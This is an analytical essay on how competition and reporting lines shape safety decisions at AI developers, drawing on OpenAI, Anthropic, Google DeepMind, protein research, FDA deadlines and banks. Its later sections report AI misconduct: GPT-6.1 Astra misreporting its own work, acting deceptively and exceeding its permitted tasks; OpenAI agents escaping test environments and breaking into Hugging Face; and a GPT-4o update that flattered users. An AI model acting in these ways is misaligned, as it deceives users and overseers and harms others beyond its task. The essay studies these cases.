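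Press reports in 2023, based on anonymous sources, attributed the firing partly to a quarrel between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to sell AI products. The published summary and the testimony both suggest that the firing had more to do with trust than with speed. The safety reviews are still relevant, because the directors may have been alarmed that they couldn't rely on what they heard about GPT-4 Turbo's review, even if they had no particular fear of the model itself.

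Musk's lawsuit did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that finding did not depend on whether jurors believed Murati's testimony. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. His lawyers had brought up the 2023 firing mainly to damage Altman's credibility, and returned to it in their closing argument, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

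The verdict also doesn't establish whether OpenAI's safety reviews were adequate. Early on, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

### Wasted work and lost people

Rivalry can also waste computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for ten trial runs, and any team needs three of them to establish how the existing method performs. A single team would have seven runs left for new ideas. If two rival teams get five runs each and won't share results, each uses three on the same groundwork, which leaves only four runs between them for new ideas.

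There is little evidence that rivalry between executives affected technical decisions at OpenAI. The memo's complaint about Altman "starting lots of new projects" referred to Y Combinator and reached Sutskever third-hand. Google is a more plausible case because its two AI laboratories worked separately until 2023. But separate laboratories can also make discoveries that a single one would miss.

An executive's reasons for leaving are harder to establish than the departure itself. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024. Harrison Dupré describes a chain of departures that began with Altman's return and included Murati's. Sutskever, however, said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He may have meant it, but he would also have found it awkward to stay under a chief executive he had tried to remove.

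Whatever their reasons for leaving, OpenAI lost two people who had been willing to challenge Altman. Sutskever's successor, Pachocki, was well qualified, but people who watch a dispute end this way may conclude that opposing the chief executive would hurt their careers. A company can then look more harmonious while its leaders hear less bad news. When those who leave start or join competing developers, as Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all did, an internal quarrel also increases competition between companies.

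### When competition helps

Some rivalry is still useful, because a rival is more likely than a friend to redo the work from the beginning. Suppose one team checking a model has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a second team of the same quality works independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second team only reads the first team's report, the chance stays close to 30%.

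Murati's call to Kwon is a small example. She distrusted Altman, so she checked a claim that a loyal colleague might have accepted, and by her account a model got its safety review as a result. Competing teams can also keep an alternative under consideration. At Meta, the dispute over whether to train models for the frontier or for the company's own apps made Zuckerberg's options clearer than if everyone had agreed with him.

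At the 2026 trial, OpenAI employee Josh Achiam described an open confrontation with Musk in February 2018. Musk had told a company-wide meeting that he was leaving, and Achiam took him to mean that he would race to build human-level AI before anyone else. Achiam objected in front of everyone that this was unsafe. Musk called him a "jackass", and Amodei later gave him a gold jackass trophy inscribed with encouragement to carry on. Achiam was helping OpenAI's case against Musk and had a stake in the company worth more than $50 million, so he had reasons to tell the story in OpenAI's favor. But in his account, he challenged the plan itself, Musk could answer him, and colleagues rewarded him for speaking up.

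Sutskever's memo, by contrast, was more about a person than a plan, and it relied on accounts that its readers had not checked. An employee who suspects the chief executive of lying can't safely raise it with him first, so secrecy is sometimes necessary. But the directors could have protected Sutskever while they interviewed the people he named, and then put the allegations to Altman before they voted. Sutskever now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

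Technical disputes are easier to judge on their merits because an experiment can often settle them. Two teams with competing training methods can agree in advance on the test, the computing budget and the date of the decision, and someone outside both teams can run the comparison. This works best with small models, since few companies would pay to train a frontier model twice. It also requires a chief executive who announces the result and sticks to it, which Murati and Sutskever both said Altman often failed to do.

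A safety review needs more protection than an ordinary technical comparison, because both rivals may want the model released, and then neither will look hard for the other's mistakes. The reviewers should know which models are due for review without relying on the executives who want to launch them. Researchers who lose an argument also need to be able to keep their jobs and reputations, because otherwise they have a strong reason to hide a trial run that shows their method failing.

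## Does speed pressure make technical decisions worse?

Leaders sometimes overrule people who raise doubts. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Both accounts give OpenAI's own version of events, but few developers have explained a bad release decision in this much detail.

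### The GPT-4o update

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many asked it for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later and mentioned the testers' doubts for the first time.

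During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

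An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. At 40%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training starts to push the model towards flattery even if nobody intends it.

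Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the finished update.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Apparently passed, since user trials normally come afterwards |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
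| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of the automated tests for launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers had no explicit instruction to look for it, and some were more worried about changes in the model's tone and style. The people deciding on the launch had good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and a vague complaint from the expert testers. They approved it, mainly because the trial users had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote. It did not name the person who made the decision or say whether anyone had proposed a delay.

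OpenAI watched the reaction for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch in the same way as other safety risks. It promised to apply this rule even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the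 effect to be subtle.

### Haste or a bad measure?

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline or a rival, and their evidence suggests that the problem was mainly the choice of measure. The company had partly trained the model to win users' approval, and then relied on that approval to decide whether the model was good enough to release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. A trial can't detect this if the same kind of judge is answering the same kind of question, and adding ten times as many users would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong result.

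A longer trial might have worked better if users who enjoyed the flattery on the first day had tired of it by the tenth. But OpenAI would still have needed to measure something other than immediate approval. A few dozen test conversations in which a user describes a reckless plan and the model has to object might have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

Speed may explain why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Its staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made this work part of the launch process. It had released five major updates to the model in less than a year. Teams on that schedule may well put off building a new test when the model keeps passing the existing ones. This is a guess, though, and a slower company could have neglected the same test for other reasons.

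Speed could also have influenced the final decision. When a tester says that a model feels wrong, the obvious response is to spend a few more days finding out why. OpenAI regarded the update as minor, and nothing in its accounts suggests that a short delay would have done much harm. If the pressure was that weak, its leaders launched out of habit, because good numbers normally meant a launch. But the lack of any mention of time pressure is not strong evidence that there was none, since a company may find it less embarrassing to admit that it lacked a test than that it was in a hurry.

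### The reports of shorter testing

People had complained about haste at OpenAI before this update. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

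Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer answer, Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company's record and said it would be acceptable to delay releases to meet its safety standards. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. His complaint was mainly about priorities and resources, so it doesn't show that any particular model received too little testing.

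In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were adequate but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

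In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months before its launch in 2023, while some testers of a new reasoning model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

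Critics and OpenAI largely agree that testing became shorter, but disagree about whether it became worse. Software can now run thousands of tests overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have produced more evidence than a month in 2023. But automation helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and it isn't obvious that running known tests faster would have revealed them sooner. OpenAI could help settle this by testing a model for several more months after release and publishing what the short test had missed.

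### A race that left measurements behind

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses structural biology to study how competition affects the quality of research. Scientists in this field compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Outsiders can measure, at least roughly, how fast and how carefully each team worked, which they can rarely do in AI.

Their theory starts with a scientist who can improve a project by working on it longer, but who risks losing most of the credit if a rival publishes first. Suppose she can publish now, with quality worth 70, or in two months, with quality worth 80. With no rival, she would wait. But suppose a rival may be working on the same protein, and whoever publishes second gets only half the credit. If the rival has a 20% chance of beating her when she publishes now and a 50% chance when she waits, she gets 63 on average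 by publishing now and 60 by waiting, so she publishes the lower-quality version.

Important projects attract more rivals, so the theory also predicts that scientists will do their most important work least carefully. Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the protein structures they solve. They studied 20,434 structures, keeping only the first deposit of each protein. They used facts a scientist could have known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of papers already written about it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They called this prediction the project's potential.

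Three measures of quality don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. The first is resolution, or how much fine detail the X-ray data contain. The second is how well the model of the protein fits the data that the scientist set aside while building it, about 10% of the total. The third is the number of bond angles that are probably errors. The archive also records when each project's team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure.

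Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve two teams racing to publish the same structure. Teams finished these projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

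Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the molecules, which made little difference. They also compared structural genomics groups, which receive federal funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Journals publish only about 20% of these groups' structures, against more than 80% of other scientists'. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, it should have been just as strong among these groups, but it was weaker.

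They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, varying at random how competitive an imagined project appeared to be. Researchers who thought the competition was fierce said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, but because of the random assignment, hidden differences between more and less competitive projects can't explain the result.

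Together, the three results make a good case that racing lowers quality, although the main comparison is between projects of high and low potential, and competition is only inferred to be the cause. The evidence on speed is a little weaker because the archive doesn't record how long a team spent growing its protein crystals, which can be the slowest part of the work. Hill and Stein therefore interpret their timing results more cautiously.

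Racing also got important structures to other scientists sooner. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment for roughly $120,000, which was more than it would have cost the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimated that science had spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures.

Developers of frontier models are in a similar position to scientists racing to solve the most sought-after protein structures, because several want the same result badly and none can see how close the others are. But a rushed protein structure mostly creates extra work for other scientists, while a rushed model can hurt its users before anyone fixes it.

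### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can put pressure on the people who check a product as well as on those who make it. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and promised them quick decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, and the fees covered about half the cost of reviewing them.

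In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They reported these problems for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

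The FDA found mistakes in the data used by Carpenter and his colleagues. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records also missed many. He published his raw data, a 151-page memo and new figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. For approvals between 1993 and 2005, the corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

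Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A difference in rates this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it depends on so few cases that errors in four or five warnings could change the result. If four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the rate near deadlines would fall from 15% to about 10%.

Selection is a bigger problem than the errors. The FDA can approve an obviously safe drug early, and it may spend longest on drugs that worry its reviewers. Approvals near the deadline would then include more of the worrying drugs, which would cause more problems later even if no reviewer hurried. It would be fairer to compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that were equally difficult to review and approved just after it, though the FDA doesn't decide at random which drugs miss their deadlines either.

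Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They found that decisions bunch up before deadlines, and again linked time constraints to safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors, and that with corrected data the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, and Carpenter was defending his earlier research.

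The drug evidence is therefore much weaker than the protein evidence. It shows that deadlines affect when officials make decisions, but whether deadlines also make those decisions worse is still disputed. A higher rate of safety problems would not prove that the deadlines were a mistake either, because patients who need a drug also suffer when approval is slow.

Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own testing. Its safety framework used to require a full assessment of its models every three months, but in 2024 it extended the interval to six. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the shorter deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

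Even six months may be too short for some questions. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. On such questions, the pace of the whole industry limits what a decision-maker can know, and one company can't fix that by giving its testers two more weeks.

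### How rivals entered Anthropic's rules

Competitive pressure usually affects technical decisions through people's judgement, where it is hard to see. In February 2026, Anthropic made it an explicit part of a rule. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whether the company must delay depends on its position relative to competitors. Earlier versions had committed it not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old approach as a set of capability levels, each with protections meant to keep risk acceptable, and a commitment to pause.

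| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
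| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The policy doesn't state the last row, but it follows from what the other rows leave out. It describes the situation in which competitive pressure is strongest. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. So the people a delay would hurt also decide whether their lead is large enough to require one.

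Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone can't achieve what they could achieve together. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

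Anthropic gives further reasons in the announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the results were often ambiguous, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic might also later need protections that one company may be unable to provide alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

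Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined the future requirements loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it more bluntly attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

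In the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a commitment, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything. In the same piece, thezvi asks why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, answers part of this charge. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post concedes that people could easily have believed Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. This is a fair defence against the accusation of bad faith, but it also confirms that the old promise was weakest when people most wanted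 to rely on it.

The argument depends on whether one company's restraint changes what the others do. If it doesn't, Anthropic is right that a pause might accomplish little. But Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and counts this as one of the policy's successes. That suggests its example has some influence, though a rival gives up far less by publishing a framework than by halting a training run.

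OpenAI can also relax its requirements in response to a careless rival. Conditional promises like these can cancel each other out. Suppose three equally advanced developers each have such a rule, and each suspects another of carelessness. All three may then carry on and truthfully say that they followed their rules. Preventing this would take an agreement or a law that binds them all at the same time, which Anthropic says it wants.

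Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It described its first changes, in April, as two minor clarifications prompted by readers (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on competitors. No public evidence shows that the company has yet used its new freedom to continue with a model that the old policy would have stopped.

### Delays that companies accepted

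Competing AI companies have sometimes paused training. The clearest case followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it tightened monitoring and security, according to its *Path to Astra*. It released Astra six days after that run began.

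Two weeks is a long delay when leading models overtake each other every month or two, and the computing power set aside for a postponed run is expensive. OpenAI's leaders could have tightened their controls while training continued, but they accepted the delay, which shows that competitive pressure doesn't always lead developers to put speed first.

But the pause came after one of OpenAI's own models had attacked another company. By then, continuing was also risky, because another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. The pause shows that leaders can respond to harm that has already happened, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have waited in June, when the danger was only a possibility and a rival might have gained from the delay. The 11-day halt in September and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update also followed incidents.

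Leaders can instead decide in advance that a certain result will make them wait, before they know which model or launch date it will affect. They don't yet know what they would lose by waiting, so they have less reason to argue for an exception. OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical level and Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead are both examples. But the same leaders can interpret or rewrite these rules once they see what they would lose.

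Some cases fall in between. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own test results, but this followed a summer of incidents. Alexandr Wang says Meta also delayed Muse for safety, but the company hasn't pointed to a rule that required the delay, and a company can describe an ordinary late launch that way.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to hold back a model if testers had a bad impression of it, even when users liked it. This gives the company a chance to show that it will choose to delay a launch. Outsiders could judge whether it does if OpenAI published, for each major launch, when it set the release date, when testing ended, and what doubts remained. If OpenAI always set the release date before testing ended and never moved the date, the promise would mean little.

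## Should the head of safety report to the head of research?

A promise to delay a model after a bad test result only works if somebody takes that result to a person who can act on it. This is a large part of a head of safety's job, and it may be harder if the person they have to convince is also their boss.

A head of safety inside the research organisation can see early results from training, suggest changes while they are still easy to make, and quickly find out who can explain an odd score. But the head of research then controls the safety team's budget, pay and promotions, and usually wants the model to launch. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive or the board can object more freely, but may not see a model until a few weeks before launch, when nobody wants to retrain it.

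Some invented numbers show why the choice is hard. Suppose a head of safety inside research learns of 90% of serious faults in time to fix them, but pushes hard enough to get a fix in only half of those cases, so the company fixes 45% of the faults. A separate head of safety might learn of only 60% in time but push hard enough in 80% of those cases, so the company fixes 48%. The two arrangements are about equally good, and a small change in any of these figures could reverse the order. A head of safety who learned of 90% of the faults in time and pushed hard enough in 80% of those cases would get 72% fixed, so it is worth asking whether a company can combine the access of the first arrangement with the independence of the second.

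### OpenAI merges safety with research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams inside research. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired that the safety teams would report to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, who already led work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under her.

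Chen wrote that the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen sharply. He said this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a reasonable argument. If a safety team needs five weeks for its tests but has only two between the end of training and the launch, it must start on unfinished versions of the model, which requires the researchers' cooperation. Glaese also has authority over some of the researchers, so she may be able to order a change that a separate head of safety would have to negotiate. In August, she announced that training runs falling short of OpenAI's new safety requirements could not proceed.

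Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same memo. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter post, points out that the safety teams now report, through Glaese, to Chen, the executive responsible for research. Chen's reason for the merger strengthens this objection. When a company releases models faster, doubts about safety threaten launch dates more often, so it becomes more useful to have someone whose career doesn't depend on meeting those dates.

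The merger was also only a partial break with past practice. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Before the merger, Heidecke's job included both training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities, so he was checking some of his own department's work.

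TNW argued that the reported breakup of OpenAI's preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes, left no single team with the whole picture of the risks. It also gave the argument for the change, that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed away while the people building the model carry on. A company can have both problems, and its organisation chart doesn't show which is worse.

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI merged the teams to weaken safety checks, as an otherwise sarcastic Gizmodo article acknowledged. The article's more generous explanation was that the industry is young and developers are still working out where in the process they need checks. But the reorganisation may have done harm. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just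 as the company found that those models had escaped their test environments. Nobody has shown that this confusion contributed to the escapes, but people are more likely to miss a warning when they aren't sure who is responsible for it.

### Who has held the safety posts?

OpenAI has spread safety work over several teams and has often changed both the teams and their leaders. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes one such team, whose seven members promoted the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 and moved all seven members to other teams in early 2026.

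| Team or post | Leader | Dates | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to other research at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to spring 2025 | Moved to healthcare uses of AI |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Moved to work on AI that improves itself |
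| AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Left, and his staff moved to other work |
| Mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Became chief futurist, then announced his departure in July 2026 |
| Research on safety and mental health | Andrea Vallone | Until late 2025 | Left |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | Left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
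| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head | Still in the post in late September 2026 |

None of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness seems to have lasted a year. Candela moved to the healthcare team, where he described himself as an intern. At the time, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left in July 2026, the same month as Heidecke, and Axios reported that the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left after less than a year.

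People left or moved for different reasons, some unrelated to safety. Madry, Candela and Scandinaro all stayed at the company, at least at first, while Weng left to start a business. But some former employees complained about how OpenAI treated safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by that August. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of such AI. When Brundage left that October, Fortune (2024) reported that he had also met obstacles to publishing. Publishing is one way safety staff can show outsiders that they disagree with their managers, so limits on it matter more when those managers also control their careers.

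High turnover among heads of safety can weaken the role even if every departure is friendly. A new head needs time to learn whose estimates are reliable and which warnings proved right, and can't easily tell whether a test has become easier to pass since the previous model. Researchers also have less reason to defer to someone who may soon leave. Jain had at least worked in the safety teams before.

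### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

One later decision gives some evidence about how the merged organisation behaves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks.

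These faults are hard for users to detect. If a user asks the model to run a set of software tests, and it runs only half but reports that they all passed, the user sees only a satisfactory report. A trial based on customer ratings could easily miss this, much as OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy.

Jain publicly explained the decision, describing a trade-off in the new model. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing. The press attributed the decision to OpenAI and did not name who made it. Under OpenAI's framework, Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release, so Jain may have made the decision,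 recommended it or only explained it afterwards.

The case counts in favour of the merger because it shows that the new arrangement did not silence every objection. A safety team inside research identified a serious problem before launch, and the company dropped a planned product shortly before its developer conference.

In July, the same week that Heidecke announced his departure, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite saying that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones, as Zeff reported. In September, after the merger, it refused to accept some bad behaviour of this kind. But the faults may not have been equally serious. OpenAI had also learned by then that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could have made any head of safety more persuasive, regardless of whom they reported to.

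OpenAI also had less to lose in September than it might have at another time. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it had a strong model to sell. It had recently paused training after another incident, and Altman had joined calls to slow AI development. A model that misreports its own work would also be a poor product for businesses, so Jain and the researchers may have wanted the same thing.

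A better test of Jain's independence would be a model that customers liked and Chen wanted to release, when a rival was ahead and Jain's evidence was uncertain. If OpenAI released such a model over Jain's objections, outsiders might never hear about it. They are much more likely to hear about a launch the company cancelled, which makes its public record look better than its full record.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

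Anthropic gives responsibility for its safety framework to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Google DeepMind has relied on committees instead. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks from future systems.

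| Developer | Who does the checking | To whom they answer | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Glaese, who reports to Chen | Training runs that miss the new safety requirements, through Glaese; no formal veto over release |
| Anthropic, under its October 2024 policy | Jared Kaplan, Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, and the board when there is a serious breach of the policy | Training or release, by refusing approval under the policy |
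| Google DeepMind, as described in 2025 | One council led by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president of responsibility; another led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | DeepMind's leadership | A plan for handling a model that reaches a warning threshold, when Google sends it to them for approval |

Kaplan had more formal power than Jain, because the 2024 policy gave the final judgement on danger thresholds to him and the chief executive together. As a founder, he was also harder to push aside than a recently promoted manager. But he was less independent, because as chief science officer he was approving models that came out of his own area of responsibility. He was probably one of the people at Anthropic best able to interpret an ambiguous test result, and one of those with the most to gain from a favourable interpretation.

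Google's councils include people from outside research, such as Ibrahim, and a group is harder to pressure than one person. But each member of a committee can assume that someone else has read the difficult parts of a document. Google's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* named the councils only as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan, so the company had some choice about which body would review one. Since August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu has had the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, so a council that opposed a launch would presumably have to persuade him.

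None of the three companies made its main safety reviewer fully independent of the people who build its models. The reason may be practical, since few people can interpret these tests and most who can are researchers. Each company also has a board above these posts, but the board can help only if it hears about a disagreement.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks offer better evidence because there are many of them and their losses are public. Traders and lenders earn a bank's money, while its chief risk officer is supposed to stop them from taking bets that could ruin the bank. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied how much standing these officers had.

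The study used company filings to score large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A 2010 draft covered 74 groups. A group scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and one of its five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted.

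Groups with high scores in 2006, before the crisis, had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. In the draft, they had also bought fewer of the private mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans without government backing) that later caused much of the damage. In the final version, which covered 1995 to 2010, groups with a higher score in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on their assets in the next. Stronger risk officers therefore don't seem to have protected banks simply by stopping them from doing business.

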